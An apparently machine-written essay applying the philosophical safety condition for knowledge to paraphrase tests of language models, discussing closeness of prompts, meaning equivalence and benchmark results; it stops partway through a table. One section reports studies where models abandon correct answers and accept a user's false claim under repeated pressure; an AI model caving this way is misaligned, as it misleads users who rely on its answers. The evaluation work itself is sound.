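# Paraphrased prompts as a test of what a language model knows

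## Safe belief, and how the idea applies to a model's answers

Language models often answer factual questions correctly, but it is harder to tell whether they know the answers. One way to approach this question is the *safety condition*, an idea from epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge. Its defenders hold that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. A simple way to look for violations in a language model is to ask it the same question in other words and see whether the answer stays right.

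In an invented example, a user asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it correctly answers "Canberra". In a new conversation, the user asks "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" and the model incorrectly answers "Sydney". The text a user gives a model is called a *prompt*. These two prompts are *paraphrases* of each other because they ask the same question in different words. Did the model know the capital when it answered "Canberra", given that such a small change in wording led to a wrong answer?

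### How a true belief can fall short of knowledge

Suppose a woman sees a clock showing twelve and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example from Bertrand Russell to introduce the debate. The woman has a true belief and a decent reason for it, since clocks are mostly right, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time, because she was right by luck.

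Some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, describes someone who happens to pass a colleague's door just as the colleague, a truthful person, is saying something on the phone. She knows what she heard, even though a moment later she would have heard nothing, because she was lucky only in getting the evidence. The luck of the woman with the clock was more damaging because, given how she formed her belief, it was an accident that the belief was true. The same distinction applies to models. It may be an accident that a model's training text mentioned Canberra at all, which is harmless, but an accident in how the model gets from the question to the answer would be damaging.

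### Sensitivity, adherence and safety

Philosophers explain the damaging kind of luck by looking at what would have happened in other situations. They call these situations possible worlds, some closer to the actual world than others. A *close case* is a situation that could easily have happened instead of the actual one.

Robert Nozick made the most popular early proposal in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a chapter from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. For a person S to know a proposition p, S's true belief in p must meet two further conditions. The first, now called *sensitivity*, is that S would not believe p if p were false. The second, now called *adherence*, is that S would believe p if p were true. Nozick means adherence to cover close cases in which p is still true but the circumstances differ a little, so a true belief can fail to meet it. In an example from Gilbert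 Harman, a country's dictator is assassinated. The first edition of the newspapers reports the killing, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person sees the report and misses every denial. That person has a true belief but does not know, because they would have dropped the belief on meeting a denial, as everybody else did.

Both conditions must hold fixed the method by which S forms the belief. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, explains Nozick's reason for this. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows that he is well. The comparison should therefore cover only cases in which she forms her belief in the same way, by looking at him. It is hard to say when two ways of forming a belief count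 as the same, and a later section discusses this problem for models.

Safety turns the conditional round. Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) recounts, that a belief is safe if S would not hold it without its being true. With the method M written in, the definitions are these:

- Sensitivity: if p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not come to believe p.
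- Adherence: if p were true in slightly different circumstances and S used M to settle whether p, S would come to believe p.
- Safety: in all close cases in which S comes to believe p by M, p is true.

Here B(p) means "S believes p", and □→ means "if it were so that ..., it would be so that ...". Ignoring how S formed the belief, sensitivity is ¬p □→ ¬B(p), adherence is p □→ B(p), and Sosa's safety is B(p) □→ p. Sensitivity and safety are contrapositives, so they would be equivalent with the plain "if" of logic, but they are not equivalent with □→. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from David Lewis. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It may also be false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would have stayed away, because her absence would have drawn him there.

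The woman's belief that it is noon, based on the stopped clock, is insensitive. If it had not been noon, say because she walked past at two minutes to twelve, the hands would still have pointed to twelve and she would still have believed that it was noon. This is also a close case in which the same method gives her a false belief, so her belief is unsafe as well. It does satisfy adherence, at least if we assume the hands stay stuck at twelve, because the clock will then lead her to believe that it is noon whenever it is noon.

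A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a technician services the clock every morning, it has never failed, and the woman believes because of this record that it is running today. In all close cases it is running, so her belief is safe. If it had stopped, she would still have trusted the record, so her belief is not sensitive. Pritchard gives the example of a colleague who has worn odd socks all day and has just left for the train. We know that she is still wearing them, although we would believe this even if a thief had taken them on the way. Much ordinary knowledge rests on this kind of induction, and requiring sensitivity would rule it out.

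The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most epistemologists now reject sensitivity, mainly for a different reason. Under sensitivity, a man can know that he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, which is an odd combination. Safety avoids this, provided that no such demon exists in any close case.

A belief can be sensitive without being safe, so safety is not simply the weaker condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Alvin Goldman in which Mary reads her temperature correctly from a faulty thermometer. In the nearest case where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. In another close case she believes a wrong reading, so her actual belief is unsafe.

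Defenders of safety disagree about how strict the condition should be. For Sosa and Timothy Williamson, a single false belief in any close case rules out knowledge. Pritchard allows no false beliefs in the closest cases but tolerates a few in more distant ones. Williamson also doubts that anyone can identify the close cases without first deciding whether the person knows. If he is right, a set of paraphrases prepared in advance could provide evidence about whether a model knows something, but could hardly settle the question alone.

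### Facts that hold in every close case

The definition of safety given above is too weak when p is true in every situation. It requires only that p be true in the cases where S believes it, so the belief cannot fail. Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, imagines a mathematician who takes an ordinary coin for an oracle and resolves to believe Fermat's Last Theorem if the coin lands heads, which it does. Her new belief is not knowledge, but it is trivially safe because there is no situation, near or far, in which she believes the theorem and it is false.

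Mathematics is only the extreme example. Pritchard remarks in a note that the same problem arises for any proposition that is true throughout the close cases, whether or not it is a necessary truth. One such proposition is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It would be false only if people had decided differently more than a century ago, and nothing that could easily have happened this morning would change it. By the definition above, a model that believes Canberra is the capital therefore believes it safely, however it arrived at the belief and whatever it answers to other wordings. Even the answer "Sydney" does not count against the belief's safety, because it expresses a different belief, not a false belief *that Canberra is the capital*.

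The usual repair is to widen the set of beliefs that count. Pritchard considers someone who decides sums by flipping a coin and arrives at 2 + 2 = 4. In a close case, the coin would have led the same person to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. That is a different proposition, but it is false and comes from the same method, so the actual belief is unsafe. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, uses another of Pritchard's examples, a broken calculator that displays random numbers and happens to show 156 for 12 × 13 when it could as easily have shown 157.

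The widening has to stop somewhere, since everybody could easily have come to believe something false about something. Ball's proposal is to stop at the question. In formal semantics it is common to treat a question as the set of its possible answers. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" then contains one answer for each candidate city, and "Canberra" and "Sydney" are rivals within a single set. Put in the terms used so far, with Q for the question:

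- Safety relative to a question: in all close cases in which S uses M to answer Q, S does not come to believe a false answer to Q.

A case that Zhao takes from Sven Bernecker shows why a limit of this sort is attractive. Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended. The customers there reliably know who won or whether it was a tie, but are often wrong about the exact score. The customer tells Mia, correctly, that the match was a tie. She could easily have heard a score instead, and it might well have been wrong. Intuitively, she still knows that the match was a tie, and safety theorists can agree, because "What was the exact score?" is a different question. By the same reasoning, a model can misstate the population of Canberra and still know that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

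Ball acknowledges that the proposal is somewhat vague, because one belief can answer several questions. For example, Sam has a broken calculator that calls every number prime. He picks a number at random, it happens to be prime, and the calculator tells him so. Sam could not easily have gone wrong about whether *that* number is prime, since the calculator never gives the other answer. But he could very easily have gone wrong about which numbers are prime, by picking another number. Ball suggests that the relevant question is the one the belief "saliently" answers, and admits that this does not always identify a single question. The problem is smaller with a language model, because the user has typed the question.

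Sam's calculator is still a reason for caution. A model that answered "yes" whenever anyone asked whether a number was prime would give the same answer about seven however the question was worded, but nobody would say it knew that seven is prime. A test can expose this fault only by changing the number.

Zhao's main objection to the repair is a case in which Roger's friend Novak is a reliable informant about the British intelligence service MI6, except on whether it keeps brains in vats. Novak wrongly believes that it does and, to hide this, tells Roger that it does not. Roger's resulting belief is true only by accident, but it counts as safe because Novak would tell the same lie in every close case and is right about everything else. A defender of safety can widen the set of relevant propositions to include some falsehood that Roger might have believed, for instance about what Novak thinks.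 Zhao argues that beliefs that are clearly knowledge would then count as unsafe too. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues, on other grounds, that Pritchard's version does not escape the problem of necessary truths either.

These objections weaken a paraphrase test less than they might seem to. If the set includes only answers to one question, Zhao's concern is that some lucky beliefs will count as safe. Defenders of safety can accept this, because they claim only that safety is necessary for knowledge. Ball gives the example of a prisoner in a maximum-security jail who tosses a coin to learn whether he will be free tomorrow and concludes, correctly, that he will not. He could not easily have been free by then, so his belief is safe under the original definition, but it is not knowledge. Likewise, a model whose answers hold up in every wording has met only one of several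 requirements for knowledge. The test is more informative when the answers do not hold up, because the model has then failed a necessary condition.

### What a change of wording can test

Training sets a language model's *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that in ordinary use stay the same from one question to the next. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. It can pick by *sampling*, a random draw in which more probable tokens come up more often, or by *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. With sampling, the same prompt may yield "Canberra" one time and "Sydney" the next, while greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, apart from the effects of small numerical irregularities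 in the hardware.

Sampling therefore adds a source of error unrelated to wording, and safety theorists would take it seriously even where the odds are small. Pritchard discusses a ticket-holder in a fair lottery who believes, from the odds alone, that her ticket has lost. Even if the odds against the ticket winning are a billion to one, her belief is unsafe, because it would be false if a few balls had fallen differently. A model that draws "Sydney" once in ten thousand tries seems similar, because the wrong answer is improbable but could come up on any draw. Greedy decoding removes this source of error, so if the answer changes, the change in the prompt caused it.

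In the Canberra example, suppose that decoding is greedy. The two prompts then go to the same weights, chance plays no part, and the capital of Australia is the same both times, so only the wording differs. The original definition of safety is therefore of no use here, and the version relative to a question applies instead. The stopped clock is a slightly misleading analogy, because its reading stays the same while the fact changes from case to case. The random calculator is a better one, because 12 × 13 is always 156 but the display could easily have shown another answer.

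A paraphrase test therefore does not test sensitivity. To find out whether the model's belief is sensitive, we would have to ask whether the model would still answer "Canberra" if Canberra were not the capital. In that case, people would have written different books and web pages, and training on them would have produced different weights. Rewording the question leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot show how a model trained on those other texts would answer. Adding "Suppose that the capital of Australia is Sydney" to the prompt does not help either, since that shows only whether the model can reason from a given premise.

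Rewording does test adherence, because the proposition stays true while the circumstances change a little, and we see whether the belief remains. The switch from "Canberra" to "Sydney" is a failure of adherence and, if the second prompt is a close case, also a failure of safety relative to the question. The two conditions differ when the model responds to the reworded question with an *abstention*, such as "I don't know". Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, describes a person with a sound memory of the date of the Battle of Hastings whose confidence comes and goes for no good reason, so that in some close cases she forms no belief about it. Pritchard holds that she knows the date, because the risk that matters for knowledge is the risk of believing something false. A model that abstained on the second wording would fail adherence, but its answer to the first could still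 be safe.

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs, and that it expresses one when it answers a plain question in apparent earnest, outside fiction, role-play or an instruction to mislead. That is open to doubt, especially when the answer changes with the wording, and a later section questions it. If we grant this for now, the objection to the first answer is that the model could easily have come to believe, by the same method, that Sydney is the capital, because the user only had to type the other sentence. The strength of this objection depends on whether the user could easily have typed that sentence, and on which other prompts count as close to the actual one.

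## Which other prompts are close, and whether paraphrases are the closest

A paraphrase test needs some standard for how close two prompts are. At least four are available, and they often conflict.

### Four measures of closeness

By one standard, two prompts are close if they are wordings of the same question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this standard to evaluate models in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They call the question an *inquiry* and each wording a *formulation*, so "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two formulations of one inquiry. At least as they apply it, the standard doesn't allow for degrees of closeness.

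Another measure of closeness is how easily the user could have typed the other wording. This depends on the user as much as on the text, and it is hard to estimate. Faghih and colleagues note that the distribution of reasonable wordings is generally unknown. They give every wording in a prepared set equal weight, which treats stilted and natural paraphrases as equally likely.

A third standard of closeness is how few characters differ. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) defines the size of a change as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. The score ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no matching characters.

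The table applies these three standards to alternatives to "What is the capital of Australia?", using Golsefid's formula for the last column.

| Alternative prompt | Same question? | Could the user easily have typed it? | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia | Yes | Very easily | 2% |
| What is the capital of Austria? | No | By a slip | 3% |
| What is not the capital of Australia? | No | Hardly | 6% |
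| Which city serves as Australia's capital? | Yes | Easily | 51% |

Rewording a question can change every word without changing the meaning, as when "How fast does sound travel?" becomes "What is the speed of an acoustic wave?" Much smaller edits can change what the question means. Adding "not" inserts only three letters and a space but reverses the question. In a question about the capital of Australia, mistyping the country as "Austria" is an easy slip that changes the right answer from Canberra to Vienna.

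The fourth standard is how similarly the model processes the two prompts. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the hidden state at their last token, after the model has processed the whole prompt but before it begins to answer. That study compares standing instructions rather than questions, and it averages over many questions because the hidden state also reflects what a question is about.

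Adding "not" can also be a small change by this standard. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted negations into questions that eight models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" In cases where the model Gemma 3 12B did change its answer suitably, negation shifted the hidden state at the last token in much the same direction across questions. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. A question and its negation can therefore share much of their processing.

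The result of the comparison also depends on the layer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tracks how strongly a model favours the right answer over the wrong one at each layer when a paraphrase causes an error. In two of its examples, the model favoured the right answer more strongly in the later layers when given the original question, but the paraphrase shifted its preference in those layers towards the wrong answer.

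Using internal similarity to judge safety has a more basic problem. Under greedy decoding, if two prompts lead to different answers, the model must have processed them differently at some point. Someone defending the model could therefore call every failed paraphrase distant, and no answer would count as unsafe. To prevent this, we need to define closeness before we look at the answers.

### What philosophers mean by "close"

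The philosophical term is no more precise. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* describes how Hawthorne separates several ideas that safety theorists express with the same word. Williamson began with the idea of danger, as when someone walks along the edge of a cliff. Others speak of objective chance, what could easily have happened, similarity between worlds, or what is normal.

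Hawthorne points out that "easily" can mean either that something would have taken little effort or that it happens in nearby situations. Safety theorists intend the second meaning. The number of changed characters is closer to a measure of effort, which makes it a poor guide to safety. For example, rewording a question may take forty keystrokes, but people do it without thinking.

Defining closeness by danger or ease also has problems. Hawthorne imagines a man facing a lion who optimistically believes that it will not attack, unaware that someone has glued it to the ground. His belief is in no danger of being false, but he does not know that he is safe. Similarly, if a program always sends a model exactly the same sentence, no other wording could easily have reached the model. Its answer then passes the test because of the program, even if the model would have handled a paraphrase badly.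 It seems better to count as close the prompts that an ordinary person with the same question could easily have typed.

Pritchard favours similarity as the measure of closeness, but it can make the standard for knowledge too demanding. Hawthorne objects that minute physical differences sometimes have strange large-scale effects, so an ordinary belief may be false even in a world almost exactly like ours. The same worry applies to prompts, since a few of the strings within two or three characters of a question might well make even a very good model answer wrongly. If every such string counted as close, the model would know almost nothing.

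Closeness may not be symmetric either. Hawthorne is drawn to normality partly because one situation can be more normal than another but not vice versa. Someone who typed a garbled question could easily have typed a clean one, but someone who typed the clean one was perhaps never likely to garble it in that particular way. The number of differing characters is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this asymmetry.

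### The argument that paraphrases are closest

The case for paraphrases draws on more than one of these ideas. It can be set out as follows:

1. The closest cases are those that could most easily have happened and that change the least of what bears on the answer.
2. A paraphrase leaves the question, the facts, the model's weights and the information in the prompt as they were.
3. A user who wanted the answer could easily have typed the paraphrase.
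4. Every other alternative changes something that a paraphrase leaves alone, or is harder to arrive at.
5. Therefore, paraphrases are the closest alternatives to the actual prompt.

Premise 1 combines ease and similarity, although the table shows that they don't always go together. Combining them is still reasonable, because requiring ease excludes unlikely strings of characters and requiring similarity excludes slips such as "Austria". But the premise doesn't determine which alternative is closer when one is easier and another is more similar.

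Premise 2 is true only to a degree. "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" makes clear that the answer is a city, while "What is the capital of Australia?" leaves a remote chance that "capital" means money. Some paraphrases also change the meaning more than others. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewrites test questions without changing their meaning. One of its methods is round-trip translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. More distant languages produce looser paraphrases. How loose a paraphrase can be and still ask the same question is a separate problem.

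Premise 3 holds for natural paraphrases but not for every paraphrase in a test set. Faghih and colleagues had a language model write alternative wordings and kept those that other language models judged equivalent. Because this procedure checks only meaning, the test set may include wordings that nobody would use.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because at least two kinds of change seem closer than a paraphrase.

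### Asking again and changing the layout

An exact repeat of a prompt is closer to it than any paraphrase. If the model samples its answers and the user sends the same prompt twice, the question, the characters and the processing of the prompt are the same, and only the random draws differ.

Rewording a question exposes errors that don't show up when it is repeated. Faghih and colleagues put seven wordings of each question to four models and sampled five answers per wording. The questions came from two factual benchmarks and one of school mathematics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on the factual benchmark TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2 percent for different wordings and 6.6 percent for the same wording. In the exception, the model answered only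 about 1 percent of the questions correctly, so its answers rarely differed in correctness. The chance that five answers were all right was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when each answered a different wording than when all five answered the same one.

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but a little variation remains. Repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, which Faghih and colleagues attribute to irregularities in the software that runs the models. Runs with different wordings differed in correctness in up to 16.4 percent of cases.

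The gap is smaller for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 such requests and their paraphrases, and scored how similar the responses were. Responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for responses to an original and its paraphrases. This score is a weak guide to factual answers, though, because sentences that give different answers can be very similar, such as "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney."

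Changes of layout are also closer than paraphrases, since they leave every word in place. In the best-known early result, Sclar and colleagues compared different templates for the same task and reported the *performance spread*, the gap between the best and the worst average result. Golsefid cites a spread from that work of up to 76 percentage points on a single task. Even a full stop can affect accuracy. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) had the early model BERT fill in the missing word in factual statements. It got 39 percent right when the statements ended in a full stop and 32 percent when they did not.

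Those were older models. Golsefid tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on 100 school mathematics problems, with five levels of severity for each kind of change. All four kept at least 80 percent of their normal accuracy at every level of both new layouts and paraphrases. Recent work still contains isolated failures. *perturber* lists a case where a model changed its answer to a science question when "Which of the following" became "Which off the following".

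It partly depends on the type of question whether layout or wording has more effect. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured how much the probability of a response changes when one prompt replaces another with the same intent. For prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, with responses y₁, y₂ and so on, they average the following quantity over all pairs:

|log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )| / Lⱼ

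Here P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives response yⱼ to prompt xᵢ, and Lⱼ is the length of yⱼ in tokens. The average is zero if swapping prompts never changes the probability of a response. With multiple-choice questions, a chat version of Llama 3 scored 1.05 when the template changed and 0.13 when the wording changed. With open-ended instructions, it scored 0.15 when the template changed and 0.41 when the wording changed. Most of the eight models in the study showed the same pattern.

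Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, report something similar for multiple-choice questions with a correct answer. Their score is the share of prompt variants that receive the model's most common answer. It was 0.94 when they reworded the instruction, 0.87 when they changed the format, 0.83 when they relabelled the options and 0.49 when they reordered them. The researchers describe translating new labels back to the original ones, but don't mention doing this for reordered options. If they did not, a model that chose the same option after its letter changed would have counted as inconsistent.

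Paraphrases are therefore the closest alternatives only once we fix the decoding and the layout. That is enough for many purposes. On the strict view of Sosa and Williamson, a paraphrase only has to be close, even if something else is closer. Which alternatives are closer matters more on Pritchard's view, where a change in the answer when the user asks again or drops a full stop counts more heavily against knowledge than a change under a loose paraphrase.

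### Translations, added context and related questions

Other alternatives are further away, as premise 4 requires. A translation asks the same question but changes nearly all the text, and only someone who writes the other language could easily have typed it. It is plausibly a close case for a bilingual user, but it is not one for most other people. The model may also be less well informed in the other language. Fierro and Søgaard tested a multilingual version of BERT on factual statements without a final full stop, and it completed 35 percent correctly in English, 27 percent in Chinese and 15 percent in Japanese.

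Adding context to a prompt leaves the question unchanged but gives the model new information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 sampled attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent, a weakness that repeating the original prompt had not revealed.

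In a case Hawthorne discusses, someone sees that a friend is sitting down. They know this even if the friend could easily have been standing while a liar said otherwise, because listening to a liar is a different method from looking. A model that repeats a false claim from its context also seems to be using a different method from the one it uses on the bare question, which suggests that such failures don't count against its knowing the answer to the bare question.

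Xu and colleagues also tested related questions, about eight for each of 2,000 facts, on what the fact presupposes, implies or is otherwise connected with. They scored each fact by multiplying the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. Among facts that Qwen3-30B always got right when asked directly, misleading peers lowered accuracy by 17.6 points for the high-scoring group and 28.8 points for the low-scoring group. Related questions therefore help to predict which answers will hold up. But, as with the score in the soccer bar, an error on a different question does not make the original answer unreliable.

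### Pressure from a user who disagrees

Disagreement is a particularly important kind of added context because it is so common. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) separated its effect from that of paraphrase by counting a fact as known only if the model answered both the original question and an independent paraphrase correctly. A simulated user then proposed the same false answer in up to four messages, first contradicting the model, then asserting the false answer confidently, then insisting, and finally appealing to authority. A model *abandoned* the fact if it explicitly accepted the false answer at any point.

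The researchers tested eight smaller models on their own machines with 1,500 questions and six larger ones through online services with a separate set of 300. In the table, B stands for billions of weights.

| Model | Facts known in both wordings | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| *Run locally, 1,500 questions* | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% |
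| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 90.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 51.7% |
| *Run online, 300 questions* | | |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 125 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 136 | 14.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 154 | 10.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 162 | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 134 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 151 | 4.0% |

The two groups are not strictly comparable, because they faced different questions and the local models ran in a compressed form. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Qwen 3.8 gave up facts more often than Qwen 3.6, which is the same size. Still, some models kept nearly all the facts that had passed the two-wording test, while others lost nearly all of them. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a similar split in group discussions where some participants kept asserting a falsehood.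 Two models knew the same 85 percent of the facts, but one abandoned 25 percent of them and the other abandoned 80 percent.

Stability under paraphrase and stability under pressure are thus different properties, and there is evidence that a prompt with added pressure is further from the original than a paraphrase is. When Dutta and colleagues asked about the facts abandoned under pressure in a new conversation, the eight local models gave the right answer in 79 to 98 percent of cases, so the false answers had mostly depended on the conversation. In a further check of 115 abandoned facts, three models answered 108 correctly when the researchers repeated the original question without the pressure, and 101 when they used a new paraphrase. That difference is too small to show much about wording, whereas the pressure had changed all 115 answers.

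"Pressure" does not name a single distance any more than "paraphrase" does. When the researchers replaced their standard one-message contradiction with twelve others, three models abandoned fewer facts, by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points.

If the case of the liar is a good guide, a model's giving in to a user does not show that its first answer was unsafe. Harman's story of the assassination, in which false denials would have changed the reader's mind, supports the opposite conclusion. But the denials in that story are already widespread, while a model answering a plain question usually has no one waiting to contradict it. Harman's verdict is more persuasive when the model does face such people, as in a discussion with hostile participants.

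### Varying the model's other beliefs

The alternatives so far all change the text that a user might send. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead vary what the model takes for granted. Suppose that a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The two beliefs look equally strong on their own, yet the one about Oslo is more fragile. Their measure, *graded belief stability*, is meant to capture this difference:

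γ(P) = the share of statements x, among the others that the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here P is a statement the model believes, Pr(P | x) is its probability given x, and t is the threshold for belief. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads hidden states and classifies a statement as true, false or neither from the model's point of view. They set t at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classified as beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to them.

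Across twelve models, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability and challenged the model on each belief three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The effects were small and uncertain, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36. The comparison counted both rises and falls in confidence, so it does not measure how often models gave in.

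This standard of closeness is very generous. It counts every statement the model does not disbelieve equally, including many that have no bearing on P, whether or not anyone could easily have raised them. It also tests whether a belief persists, not whether it is true. A model could stably believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but that belief could never be safe, because it is false in the actual case and every case is close to itself.

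## What it takes for two questions to mean the same

A wrong answer to a reworded question counts against the original answer only if both wordings mean the same thing. Some apparent failures under paraphrase disappear when "the same" is defined more strictly.

### Four standards

Two questions meet the strictest standard, *synonymy part by part*, if we can turn one into the other by swapping words or phrases for synonyms. A word may replace a longer phrase, as "fortnight" replaces "a period of fourteen days". Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, worked out a version for statements and proposed that two statements express the same belief only if such swaps can turn one into the other.

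Church required synonyms, not just expressions that necessarily apply to the same things. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that the positive integers n below 3 are exactly those for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Someone can doubt this without doubting that the positive integers below 3 are below 3, so the two descriptions are not interchangeable when we report what people believe.

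*Mutual entailment* is a looser standard. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Questions are neither true nor false, so they need their own definition. In *Partitioning Logical Space*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990) say that a question Q entails a question R if, in every possible situation, a complete true answer to Q also gives a complete true answer to R. "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", because a full list of the walkers shows whether Mary is one of them. Two questions are equivalent if each entails the other.

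Let Ans(Q, w) be the set of all situations in which the complete answer to Q is the same as it is in situation w. Then:

- Q entails R if Ans(Q, w) ⊆ Ans(R, w) for every w.
- Q and R are equivalent if Ans(Q, w) = Ans(R, w) for every w.

Suppose Mary and Bill are the only people who could be walking. There are four possible situations: both walk, only Mary does, only Bill does, or neither does. "Who walks?" has a different answer in each, so it divides them into four groups of one. "Does Mary walk?" divides them into two groups of two, depending on whether Mary walks. Each of the four groups fits inside one of the two, so the first question entails the second, but the second does not entail the first.

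Under Groenendijk and Stokhof's partition theory, "Who will go to the party?" and "Who will not go?" are equivalent, since a full answer to either settles the other. This is awkward for a paraphrase test because, as Groenendijk and Stokhof point out, the short answer "John and Mary" means opposite things in the two cases. Models often give short answers, and a program that expected the same one both times would mark a correct model wrong. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* contrasts partition theories with answer-set theories, which avoid this problem by identifying a question with the set of its possible answers. The two questions then differ in meaning, because "John will go" belongs to the first set and "John will not go" to the second.

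The other problem is that the definition above treats different arithmetic questions as the same question. "What is 12 × 13?" and "What is 2 + 2?" each have the same true answer in every possible situation, so each puts all situations in one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes the corresponding problem for statements: if a proposition is just the set of situations in which it is true, there is only one necessary truth, and any child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 believes every mathematical truth.

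Under a still looser standard, two questions mean the same if they actually have the same correct answers. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is Australia's largest inland city?" both have the correct answer "Canberra", but they are different questions, since another city might have been the largest inland one. Theorists also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists accept the full sentence naming Jimmy Carter, one accepts only the bare name, and another would even accept that it was someone over three inches tall.

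The loosest standard is *serving the same intent*, which means that a person who asked either question would want the same information. "Can you tell me the capital of Australia?" is literally a yes-or-no question, but people who ask it almost always want the same information as those who ask "What is the capital of Australia?" This standard depends on the user as well as the words, so two users can ask for different information with the same question. Someone who asks "Who likes Mary?" may want the name of everyone who likes her or, as *Semantics of Questions* notes, of at least one person who does.

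### Most paraphrases are only approximate

Many everyday paraphrases fail the stricter standards. Bhagat and Hovy write in *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013) that logicians require exact equivalence, while linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence. Bhagat and Hovy count "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, although only the second sounds like a complaint.

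Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce approximate paraphrases. They tested each kind by asking two annotators whether the sentences in ten pairs were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95 percent of synonym swaps and 85 percent of changes between active and passive, but only 60 percent of changes that replaced a verb with a noun for the person doing it, such as "Pat teaches Chris" to "Pat is Chris's teacher". Each kind received only twenty judgements, so a single judgement shifts the figure by five points and small differences between kinds are weak evidence.

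The annotators' approval does not reliably show whether a change preserves the truth. They accepted 70 percent of changes from an event to its possible outcome. Bhagat and Hovy's example of this kind of change is from "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube". Questions based on those two sentences could easily have different answers.

Changes that depend on outside knowledge are also common in some collections. In a sample of 30 pairs from Microsoft Research's paraphrase collection, they made up 32 percent of all changes, while synonym swaps made up 19 percent. In a sample from a collection of alternative translations, they made up 6 percent and synonym swaps 37 percent.

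### Five hard pairs

The standards give different verdicts on pairs that a researcher might well put in a test set.

| Pair | Synonymous part by part? | Mutual entailment? | Same correct answers? | Same intent? |
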